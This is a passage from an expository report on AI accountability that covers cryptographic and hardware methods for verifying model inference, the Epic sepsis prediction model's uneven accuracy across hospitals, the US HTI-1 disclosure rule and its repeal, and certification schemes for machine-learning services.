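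*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes a similar approach. The host commits to a run in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals one path through the network, including the activations and weights along it. A client can check the path in about 12 milliseconds, but the security depends on an assumption, supported by experiments, about how activations differ between models.

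### Why customers of closed models cannot replay answers

To replay an answer from Claude or GPT, a customer would need the secret weights, the seed and the exact text the model received, including the provider's hidden instructions and any hidden reasoning. As Song points out, a customer of a closed model never has these, so neither Token-DiFR nor activation fingerprints can help.

The provider has what it needs to check its own servers. With Anthropic's missing-token bug in mind, Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault in which the software ignored the model's scores for 1% of tokens and picked at random from the leading candidates. The standard average missed the mildest version of this fault on Qwen3-30B-A3B. A variant that counts only rare, large gaps perfectly separated faulty from fault-free batches with 10,000 tokens. Anthropic's real bug depended on batch size and hardware, so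 a provider would have to sample live traffic rather than run a fixed test.

An outside auditor could do the same under a confidentiality agreement. That would give customers an independent forum, though they would have to trust the auditor and the provider would have to give the auditor access.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some chips can run a program in a protected area designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering it. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs the fingerprint with a key tied to the manufacturer, producing a statement called an attestation. A customer can compare the signed fingerprint with the expected one without seeing the model's weights, provided that someone trustworthy has confirmed which model and software the expected fingerprint belongs to.

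The protection reduces throughput modestly. Song cites measurements on an NVIDIA H100 showing a drop of 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15.4% with one. But the customer has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and trust that the chip resists attacks that infer secrets from timing or power use. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's own paper on the H100 excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its guarantee. This exclusion matters because the suspected company may have the machine in its own building.

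GPU attestation also doesn't cover the Google and Amazon chips that run part of Anthropic's service. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs outlined a scheme that measures each stage of a server's start-up and releases decryption keys only if the measurements match, but they called it an early sketch. noze concludes that a company today can show an auditor only a log, and that Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't log model requests unless the customer turns logging on.

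### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, then sends each answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it from the given prompt. The customer can check the proof without the weights or a special chip.

To build a proof, software rewrites the model's arithmetic as equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so a false equation will almost certainly fail at a point chosen at random. Song's system draws its points from about 2¹⁹² numbers. If *d* is 1,000, a false equation has less than a 1 in 10⁵⁴ chance of passing. Checking is therefore quick, but the provider has to express an enormous number of multiplications as polynomial equations.

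The early systems were slow. Of the 2024 systems, ZKML took about an hour to prove a run of an 81-million-parameter GPT-2 on 128 virtual processors, and zkLLM took 803 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on one GPU. The system Qu, Sun and colleagues presented in *zkGPT* (2025) took 21.8 seconds for GPT-2 on ordinary processors. Another 2025 system took 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter Llama.

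Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, which comes from multiplying 803 seconds by 2,000. This is probably far too high. *Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM's cost at 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter and token. For 13 billion parameters, that gives

803 ÷ (13 × 10⁹ × 30.2 × 10⁻¹²) ≈ 2,045 tokens

so the 803 seconds apparently covered about 2,000 tokens at once. Once an answer is finished, a provider can prove all its tokens together, in minutes rather than days.

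Proofs have since become possible for much larger models. In November 2026, Anthropic and academic partners released FlashProve, an open-source prototype. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that it proves 110 tokens a second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the overhead is still 70 to 95 times that of ordinary inference. *Sable* proves models of about 30 billion parameters and fixes every rounding step, but does not yet hide the weights.

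Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. A proof tied to the developer's published commitment would expose the substitution. Auditors have had to test some resellers with trivia questions, and such proofs could protect those resellers' customers.

FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while commercial servers use rounded decimals. The two versions can choose different tokens when the top candidates have nearly equal scores, so an honest provider may be unable to prove the answer it actually gave. Song, an independent researcher, designed FlashProve-Next to avoid this problem. The server runs normally and records its intermediate values. Afterwards, the provider commits to the record and proves that randomly chosen pieces are correct within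 a rounding tolerance.

If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, *k* random samples all miss it with probability (1 − σ)^k. A provider could also keep generating new records until it gets a lucky sample. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, and with σ at one half and 105 samples the chance that any of them succeeds is at most

2⁶⁴ × 0.5¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹

or about 1 in 2 trillion. The full design takes 105 samples from each of three groups, 315 in all. At this setting, however, a provider could skip just under half the work in every answer and still pass. Song accepts the gap because the common ways to cheat, such as using a cheaper model or quantizing the weights, affect far more than half. Lowering the limit to 10% would make a proof about 6.6 times as expensive.

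So far, Song has proved complete answers only from small models. For the 600-million-parameter Qwen3-0.6B, a proof with 153 samples took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as generating the answer. Song also proved an answer from a 4-billion-parameter model, but with only six samples, too few for a strong guarantee. A test on a 30-billion-parameter model covered one component, disclosed some of the weights and did not link the result to the server's answer.

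Given the resources each proof requires, a provider would prove only a sample of its answers. Song suggests 1%, chosen after the provider has committed to all of them. If the provider had used the wrong model for 500 answers, the chance that the sample would include at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. A customer disputing a single answer would usually have no proof for it, unless the provider had kept the record and could still make one.

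| Method | What the customer must trust | What the checker needs | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | The reference copy and its settings | Weights, full prompt, seed | One pass through the model |
| Activation fingerprints | The reference copy and its settings | Weights, full prompt, about 8 bytes per token | One pass through the model |
| Committed activations | Whoever generated the parameters | The published model, some internal values | 0.97% more time for the host |
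| Secure hardware | The chip's manufacturer | A signed measurement | 2.9% to 15.4% of throughput |
| Full zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and its software | The proof and the model's architecture | 70 to 95 times ordinary inference |
| Sampled zero-knowledge proof | The same, and the chosen tolerances | The proof | About 103 times for a very small model |

### What a valid proof leaves open

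All these methods check whether a server did what its operator said it would do. Like exact replay, they can't show that the answer was right or that the model suited the task.

A check against the specified model would have caught at most three of Anthropic's six faults. The stray characters and the missing top token were errors in computation, so the check should have exposed both. It would probably have exposed the misrouting too, if the specification covered the servers' configuration. It would have missed the three product changes of 2026 (a lower effort setting, a shortened history and a new length limit), because in each case the model correctly processed what Claude Code sent it. A commitment to the system prompt would reveal that the prompt had changed, but not that the new one made the answers worse.

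Song's design also does not cover whether the information a model gets from outside tools is true, or small changes that a provider makes to the output after doing the full computation. A commitment also does not show that the hidden weights are any good. Song describes an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider commits to weights that make most of a supposedly large model do almost nothing. Someone would have to test the committed model to rule that out.

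In the case of the student wrongly flagged by exam-proctoring software, a proof could show that the cloud company ran the facial recognition model it had promised. The vendor could then no longer blame the error on a secret change of model. The student would still need someone to examine how often the promised model misidentifies people and why the university relied on it.

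## A sepsis warning model used in many hospitals

Hospitals that used the Epic Sepsis Model knew which model they were running, so they would have learned nothing from a proof of inference. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Sepsis is an organ-damaging reaction to severe infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths. Epic designed the model to warn staff early, but in a test at one large hospital it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

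### What the model computes and who controls it

Every 15 minutes, the software reads each patient's record and produces a score between 0 and 100. The 2018 version used logistic regression, which multiplies each fact in the record by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each *x* is a fact, such as whether a doctor has ordered an antibiotic, and each *b* is a weight learned from past patients. The weights were the same in every hospital.

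Epic chose the inputs and trained the weights. Each hospital decided how high a score should trigger an alert and who should receive it, and its nurses and doctors decided what to do next.

A hospital could see the scores and what later happened to its own patients, but not how the model performed elsewhere. Epic shares the full details of how it developed the version released in 2022 only with its customers. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites a video meeting with two people from Epic as its source for the company's own accuracy figures.

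### The 2021 test at Michigan Medicine

An earlier study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), examined 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, in 2018 and 2019. The researchers compared the model's scores with the patients' records, which showed sepsis in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or about 7%.

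The study measured the model's accuracy by AUC, here the chance that a patient with sepsis scored higher than one without it. The AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83.

With the alert threshold at 6, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. It still flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Of the flagged patients, 183 had sepsis that doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics, so staff would have had to check about 38 patients to find one whom the alert might have helped.

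Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It also objected that the study ignored the tuning a hospital should do before it uses the alerts. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of alerts, but the model would then have missed at least as many cases. Changing the threshold could not have raised the AUC, which measures performance across all thresholds. Because the weights were fixed, a hospital could tune little else in the model.

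Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports published AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. According to Dutta and colleagues, the lowest figure comes from a study that counted only the scores produced before treatment began. When that study counted all scores, the AUC was 0.62. Much of the model's weak performance there apparently came from detecting how doctors responded to patients they already suspected of having sepsis.

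The highest figure comes from a study that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes. It also found that the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after an alert based on the model came into use. Dutta and colleagues caution that staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment does not improve.

### The 2022 version

Epic released a new version in November 2022. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. Hospitals can train it on their own patients' data. At Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, Epic set the model's structure, inputs and training settings. The group matched those inputs to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 visits.

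This arrangement makes responsibility harder to assign, because poor performance may come from Epic's design, the hospital's data or a mistake in matching the model to the data.

Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. The 2018 version had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84, and the 2022 version did better at every site:

| 2022 version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
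|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases with no usable score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

An alert threshold copied from one hospital to another could be badly wrong. At Michigan, a threshold of 14 caught only 60% of sepsis cases, so Emory's higher threshold of 37 would have caught fewer.

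The 60% also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, and at Michigan 30.1% of sepsis cases met the definition in that period. Of all Michigan's sepsis cases, the model therefore caught

(1 − 0.301) × 0.60 ≈ 0.42

or 42%. The same calculation gives 54% for Emory. All four health systems had trained the model on their own patients before using it, so the study does not show how well it works without that step.

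In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used the 2018 version of its sepsis model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the 2022 version.

### How one model gives different results at two hospitals

The mix of patients alone can change the AUC a great deal. Suppose a model ranks a sepsis patient above someone with a minor injury 98% of the time, but above someone who is seriously ill for another reason only 75% of the time. At one hospital, 80% of the patients without sepsis have minor injuries and 20% are seriously ill. At another, the proportions are reversed. The AUCs are

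0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.934

0.20 × 0.98 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.796

although the model treats every individual patient in the same way at both.

Similarly, within Mass General Brigham, the 2022 version had an AUC of 0.89 across all 198,494 visits that Dutta and colleagues studied, but only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. About two-thirds of all visits ended without the patient being admitted, and those patients were mostly easy to tell apart from people with sepsis. The mix of patients may also explain part of the difference between the four health systems. The typical visit lasted about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, 22 hours at Michigan and 30 hours in Oregon.

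How common sepsis is affects how far staff can trust an alert. Suppose a model catches 60% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. If *r* is the share of patients with sepsis, the share of flagged patients who have it is

0.60r ÷ (0.60r + 0.10(1 − r))

At Oregon's sepsis rate of 7.1%, 31% of alerts would be correct, compared with 12% at MetroHealth's rate of 2.2%. Nurses at MetroHealth would see far more false alarms for each real case and might start to ignore the alerts.

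Treatment habits also affect the alerts, especially in the 2018 version, which used antibiotic orders as an input. In an invented example, an antibiotic order adds 4 points to a score and the alert threshold is 6. A patient whose other signs are worth 3 points scores 7 in a hospital where doctors order antibiotics as soon as they suspect infection, but 3 in a hospital where they wait for test results. Only the first hospital gets an alert, and its doctors are already treating the patient.

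Even with the same scores for the same patients, the result depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions to the visits at Mass General Brigham:

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

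The percentages in the last column are for thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms. The model's AUC is highest under SEP-1, but that definition yields fewer than half as many cases as Sepsis-3, so a smaller share of alerts are correct. A vendor and a hospital could each choose a definition in good faith and report quite different accuracy. The Michigan study used a version of SEP-1, and Wong and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between clinical and non-clinical definitions may help explain why Epic's early figures were better than outside researchers' figures.

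An average from other hospitals therefore can't show whether a bad result at one hospital is a fault. According to Wong and colleagues, Epic's tests of the 2022 version at three sites gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Michigan's 0.82 is slightly lower, but Michigan has more complicated patients. A hospital that measured 0.70 would have a stronger case that the model was faulty, yet Epic could still blame unusual patients, a different definition of sepsis or badly matched inputs. For the hospital to prove a fault, the contract would have to state which patients and definition of sepsis to use, what share of cases the model must catch at that hospital, and how many false alarms are allowed.

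### Would explaining the alerts have helped?

Critics of opaque models often ask for an explanation of each decision. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, de Laat (2017) adds opacity to Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability and considers two ways to reduce it. Developers can interpret a finished model or build one that people can understand from the start. De Laat wants developers to favour understandable models even if they are less accurate. De Laat would also give full access to oversight bodies but not to the public, partly because people could use the details to game the system.

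In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that after-the-fact explanations are inadequate for high-stakes decisions. An explanation simpler than the model must disagree with it in some cases, since otherwise the explanation could replace the model. A doctor who reads the explanation cannot tell whether the patient is one of those cases.

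Joshua Kroll, also a computer scientist, argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018) that no system is inscrutable by nature. People build software for a purpose and decide that it is fit for a use. Others can examine those decisions, along with the system's inputs, outputs and effects, even if its inner workings are hard to follow. Kroll argues that when outsiders can't do this, it is usually because of the power of those who build and run the system. Kroll therefore wants policymakers to demand rigorous design, testing and operation, and not to accept inscrutability as an excuse.

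The 2018 version fits Kroll's account well. Logistic regression is one of the easiest kinds of model to interpret, and anyone with the weights could have calculated exactly how much each fact added to a score. Secrecy, one of Burrell's kinds of opacity, kept the public from doing so. The 2022 version is much harder to interpret but more accurate, which counts against a strict preference for simple models. However, Epic introduced local training and changed the method in other ways at the same time, so the extra complexity may not be the reason for the improvement.

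Explanations of single alerts would probably not have exposed the failure at Michigan. The model raised no alert for the 1,709 cases it missed, so there would have been nothing to explain. It also raised 6,128 false alarms, and an explanation of one might have correctly listed a fast pulse and low blood pressure, which are good reasons for concern. A doctor would have had to check many cases to see how often the model was wrong, which is a way of testing the model that doesn't require explanations.

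Explanations could have helped to find a cause, though. If many alerts had listed an antibiotic order among the main reasons, someone might have noticed that the model was responding to doctors' own suspicions. Explanations can also help a nurse decide what to do about a single patient, where an error rate doesn't help much.

Local testing measures the failure directly, and a large hospital can do it quickly. Suppose a hospital expects the model to catch 60% of cases. In a sample of 100 cases, the standard error is

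√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.049

or about 5 percentage points, so a model that caught only 33 would clearly be falling short. At the rate in the 2021 study, Michigan Medicine would have 100 sepsis cases in about two weeks. The test need not affect patients either. Mass General Brigham ran the 2022 version silently for over five months, storing the scores without showing them to doctors. Yet Wong and colleagues say that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them internally.

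These tests can also undercount the cases the model misses. Sepsis-3, as researchers compute it from hospital records, counts only patients who received antibiotics and had a sample taken for culture. If neither the model nor the staff noticed that a patient had sepsis, the test would not record a missed case.

Epic and the hospital also have to divide the duties Kroll describes. Epic can test its design at several hospitals and publish the results, but the hospital has to check how well the model works on its own patients and decide whether the alerts are worth the interruptions.

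### The US disclosure rule and its removal

Since January 2025, a federal rule, HTI-1, has required developers to give hospitals some of the information they need for such checks. It comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which oversees the certifying of record software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) defines the predictive tools covered by the rule as those whose models "derive relationships from training or example data", a definition that fits both versions of Epic's model.

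Developers of certified software must disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is meant for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Developers must also manage the tool's risks. They must make the disclosures to what Healthcare Dive describes as a limited set of identified users, so patients have no right to see them.

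ONC has decided to drop both requirements. It proposed this in 2025, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. It released the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule also ends certification audits of how developers monitor their models for drift, a loss of accuracy as conditions change. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to the US Government Accountability Office's procedural review, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The disclosure requirement remains in force until then.

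ONC argues that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while caring for patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal non-discrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the main readers are the hospital staff who buy and oversee software, which is a good answer to ONC's point about clinicians. Nonalgorithmic adds that the FDA does not review many of these tools as medical devices, which leaves only the non-discrimination rule to cover them.

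The disclosures alone would not have exposed the problem at Michigan, because the developer supplies the performance figures and Epic's were much better than the hospital's own. They also did not quickly end use of the 2018 version, which more than 100 organisations still had seven months after the requirement began. But a hospital committee that knew how Epic had tested the model, and against which definition of sepsis, would have had good reason to run its own test.

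Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask again whenever the developer updates the model. Small hospitals have less power to insist on this and fewer patients to check the answers against. Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals together recorded 102 Sepsis-3 cases in five and a half months. One hospital of that size would need most of a year to record 100.

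## A scheme for certifying services built on learned models

Certification is meant to help buyers such as a small hospital that can neither test a model nor bargain with its developer. A trusted body checks a product once, and every buyer can use the result. Software has had such schemes since the 1980s, when the US Department of Defense published security criteria known as the Orange Book.

The process starts with what Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, call a certification model:

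CM = ⟨p, ToC, E⟩

Here *p* is the property, such as confidentiality. *ToC* is the target of certification, the application under examination. *E* is the method for collecting evidence, usually a set of tests. A certification authority writes the certification model and an accredited laboratory carries out the tests. If the results support the property, the authority issues a certificate.

Certificates also help developers who build applications from other companies' services. CONCORDIA, a European cybersecurity project, explains that these developers can choose services by their certificates. They can also infer an application's properties from those of its services. Services can change from one run to the next, so later schemes added monitoring and repeated tests. In *Multi-Dimensional Certification of Modern Distributed Systems*, Anisetti, Ardagna and Bena object that existing methods examine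 only the finished software. Their approach also covers how developers made it.

### Why learned models don't fit

In their 2023 proposal, four computer scientists at the University of Milan argue that learned models cause problems at every step of certification. The target is traditionally a list of components with unambiguous behaviour, but a learned model's behaviour is ambiguous. An authority can normally define a property first and choose the tests later, but "robustness" has no agreed meaning for a model until someone specifies the attacks it must withstand, so the definition has to include the test.

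Traditional evidence is also incomplete, because tests of a service's interface do not examine the training data that shaped its behaviour. Anisetti and colleagues compare examining that data to assessing a programmer's experience and skills, which ordinary certification does not do.

They attribute these problems to non-deterministic behaviour, but deterministic models cause most of them too.

### Three kinds of evidence about a malware detector

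The scheme uses three certification models for the same property, one each for the training data, the training process and the finished model. The authority can issue separate certificates or combine the results by a rule it has set in advance.

The worked example is a neural network that detects malware from a computer's performance figures. An attacker might try to hide malware by altering those figures slightly, so the property to certify is robustness against such attacks.

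| Part | Requirement | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | No samples planted to mislead the model | None found | Pass |
| Training process | Two protective techniques | Neither used | Fail |
| Finished model | Catches more than 95% of disguised malware | Caught none | Fail |

One of the two techniques, adversarial training, adds correctly labelled examples of disguised malware to the training data. The other, randomized smoothing, uses random noise to make a model less sensitive to small changes in its input.

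Testing the finished model would have been enough to refuse a certificate. Anisetti and colleagues argue that the other two checks help explain the failure, because the training had included no protection. This is plausible, but they did not retrain the detector with the two techniques to see whether it improved. The separate results could still be useful when one company supplies the data and another trains the model, since here they would rule out one possible cause for which the data supplier would be responsible.

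The result also depends heavily on how robustness is defined. In 2024 the group applied the scheme to its own detector again, alongside two others (Bena, 2024). The detector earned a robustness certificate, although in one experiment altered figures still hid every malware sample. The new definition required only that an attacker would need complete control of the computer to alter the figures, and the detector had to pass on only one of the parts examined. This definition is arguably reasonable, because real attackers would have to change the malware itself, which is harder than editing recorded figures. But a buyer who saw only the word "robustness" could not tell which test the detector had passed.

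### Choosing between models at run time

A certificate describes a model at the time of the test. *Continuous Management of Machine Learning-Based Application Behavior* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to keep a property stable afterwards. The provider trains several models, keeps testing them while the service runs, and switches when another model does better.

The example is software that estimates bail for courts, and the property being checked is fairness. For each case, the software makes copies of the defendant's record with every combination of gender and race. It uses a model to estimate bail for each copy and measures how much the amounts vary. If the variance is below a set limit, the model passes.

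The software chooses which model to test on each case using a method developed for choosing between slot machines. It counts each model's passes, α, and failures, β. It then draws a random number from each model's Beta(α, β) distribution, which shows how likely each possible pass rate is given those counts, and tests the model with the highest number. Models with good records are tested more often, but those with few tests are still sometimes chosen.

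A round of testing ends when simulations suggest, with 95% probability, that another model would be at most 1% better than the current favourite. The software then ranks the models by

α ÷ (α + β)

and uses the top one for the next round. A model with 110 passes and 2 failures scores 110 ÷ 112, or about 0.98.

The software can carry over part of the old counts into each round, because starting from zero would make it switch models often. With a 10% memory, 110 passes become 11, and 2 failures become 0.2, which the software raises to the minimum of 1. If the model in use falls too far behind during a round, the second-ranked model replaces it early.

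The team tested this on Connecticut's records of people held in jail before trial, using more than 3 million entries for training. They trained five models of the same simple type and dropped one that had never come first in a preliminary comparison. In ten experiments, the software changed models an average of 34 times with a 5% memory, 20 times with 10% and 16 times with 25%. A larger memory made the software more stable but increased its error, measured as how far each choice differed from the one it would have made without memory. This error was 49% higher with a 25% memory than with 5%.

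The results at the end of the round showed that 89% of early replacements had been necessary. In 93% of those cases, the second-ranked model was the right replacement, so about 83% of early replacements were both necessary and correct.

All these figures compare the software's choices with its own rankings. They do not measure how fair the bail amounts were, and even the best available model may be unfair. Switching models also adds a source of inconsistency, because two defendants with identical records could get different bail estimates if the software changed models between their cases. Anyone investigating a complaint would need to know which model was in use at the time.

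### Later schemes and standards

*Towards the Assessment of Trustworthy AI*, published by Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues in December 2025, lists 21 checks for reliability, transparency, fairness, privacy and robustness. It illustrates them with a model that outlines tumours in MRI scans and was trained without pooling the data in one place. To pass the check on data diversity, the developer must have used scans from at least three manufacturers' machines. Another check requires the developer to compare the model with one trained centrally, but the example sets no minimum score, so a developer could pass even if the result was poor.

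*A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*, by Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, followed in May 2026. A language model can meet a request in several acceptable ways, so the scheme has the authority list these in advance, with checks for each. For example, if someone asks for a configuration file that keeps a service available, the model might specify several copies of the service or a system that adds copies as demand grows. In the first case, the laboratory checks that the file also provides a way to direct traffic between the copies. In the second, it checks the minimum and maximum number of copies.

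The scheme collects evidence on the model's original training, its adaptation to a task, its use and its output. If the developer keeps the training secret, the laboratory omits that evidence or relies on the developer's documents. A certificate for a service built on a closed model could therefore lack the evidence about training that distinguished the 2023 scheme from ordinary testing.

Standards bodies and certification companies have also begun to cover learned models. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) proposes specifications for the arithmetic routines that models run on different chips, which a laboratory could use to test whether the routines work correctly. It names ISO/PAS 8800:2024, on AI in road vehicles, as the closest existing standard, and says no body yet exists to certify machine-learning systems in this way.

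TÜV Austria's *Trusted AI* is a commercial scheme that the company calls the world's first for machine learning. It starts with supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) reports that the scheme's full catalogue is not public, so other auditors cannot apply it. *AI Assessment in Practice* describes a scheme from a joint academic and industry project. This scheme uses Jira, a program for managing requirements, to help keep systems compliant as they change.

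The Milan group ran its own tests, and none of its papers reports a certificate from an independent authority. Bena and colleagues say their scheme still has limited real-world applicability, partly because the authority has to list every acceptable behaviour by hand.

### What a certificate means when correctness is a rate

The malware detector had to catch more than 95% of disguised samples. If a laboratory tests 100 samples and passes any detector that catches at least 96, a detector that catches only 93% in the long run would still pass about 16% of the time. The certificate should therefore give the number of samples and the margin of error as well as the result.

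A stricter laboratory could allow no misses. A detector with a true detection rate of 95% would pass a test of *n* samples with probability 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 59 samples. But a detector with a true rate of 99% would fail the 59-sample test about 45% of the time.

The 2026 scheme sets a much lower standard in one of its experiments. Bena and colleagues asked two models to write configuration files for a cloud-security program. Each model wrote ten files per prompt and passed if at least one file met all the mandatory security requirements. Code Llama passed with one secure file in ten for one prompt and four in ten for another. It failed with the least and most detailed prompts. If each file has an independent 10% chance of being secure, the model's chance of passing is

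1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Bena and colleagues defend this kind of rule by noting that developers often generate several outputs and keep the best. This is a good defence if the service includes a reliable check that selects the secure file, but the certificate should then cover the check too. Without such a check, a customer who used the first file would get an insecure one nine times in ten.

They also tested a part of the program that recommends security checks from a list. They gave four models the same list in two orders and measured the share of recommendations that changed. The average share for each model ranged from 52% to 76%, though random sampling may explain some of the changes, since they ran each order only once. The authority may set a maximum for this figure or just record it. A certificate could state, for example, that reordering the list changed 64% of one model's recommendations.

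Supporters can reply that the certificate includes the definition and the evidence, so a buyer can see the 64% and choose another service. Such a certificate is useful to a buyer who reads it, but is closer to a test report than a seal of approval.

When a service has a certified error rate, a court or regulator can check whether the deployer used it under the conditions in the certificate, but the rate doesn't show who was at fault for a single wrong answer.

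### When a certificate should lapse

A certificate that covered only a model's weights would have remained valid through all six of Anthropic's faults. Code Llama's results show that changing the prompt can also determine whether a model passes. The certificate therefore has to cover the prompts, settings and serving software, but providers change these often, and a full test after every change would be expensive.

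In *Continuous Certification of Non-Functional Properties Across System Changes*, Anisetti, Ardagna and Bena argue that existing schemes detect changes poorly and so plan retests badly. They propose modelling the system's behaviour so that the laboratory can skip unnecessary retests. The 2023 proposal adds that certification should guide developers to update a model in ways that preserve its certified properties.

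A certificate can also become out of date when the software stays the same. A hospital's patients or its doctors' prescribing habits may change, making a sepsis model less accurate. Regular tests would detect this, but they would also produce false alarms. If a monthly test wrongly fails a healthy model 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false failure in a year is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

Reducing that to 5% a year would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.43% per test. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 97% to 95% would then take about 1,000 labelled requests a month, compared with 540 for the single test of the insurer's supplier. A provider with many customers could afford this, and the customers would share the cost. The authority could also repeat a failed test before withdrawing the certificate.

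Bena and colleagues leave the rules for a certificate's life cycle, and the role of each party, to future work. Those rules would have to settle who reports a change, who pays for the new test and who warns customers when a certificate lapses.

### Whether certificates combine

The 2023 proposal suggests that existing methods for combining certificates might work for learned models in some cases, but leaves the problem open. The 2026 paper certifies the three parts of its program separately and does not assess the program as a whole. The part that explains security results to users failed because its vocabulary was too difficult.

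Accuracy is the easiest property to combine, as in the insurer's case, but only if each model keeps its certified accuracy on the inputs it gets from the others.

Combining fair models may not produce a fair service. Suppose an employer uses two screening models, each of which accepts half of the men and half of the women, and an applicant must pass both. If the models accept the same men, 50% of men pass both. If each model accepts only half of the women the other accepts, 25% of women pass both. Men are then twice as likely to get through, even though each model could correctly be certified as accepting men and women at equal rates.

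Privacy can depend on the application as well as the model. An attacker can sometimes tell from a model's predictions whether someone's record was in the training data. Anisetti and colleagues point out that the attack they consider fails if the application returns only a label, such as "malware". If a deployer later displays the model's probabilities as well, the protection could disappear even though the model is unchanged.

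A deployer therefore needs an end-to-end test of the finished service, even if every part has a certificate. The deployer can still use the separate certificates to see which conditions each part depends on, and those conditions are the first things to check when the whole service fails.

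## Experiments on finding which AI agent caused a failure

An end-to-end test can show that a service has failed, but someone still has to find the part that caused the failure. This is particularly hard when the parts are agents built on language models. In a multi-agent service, one agent might plan the work, another search the web and a third write code. They pass instructions and results to one another in ordinary language. Magentic-One, which researchers often study, has five agents, including one that operates a web browser and one that reads local files.

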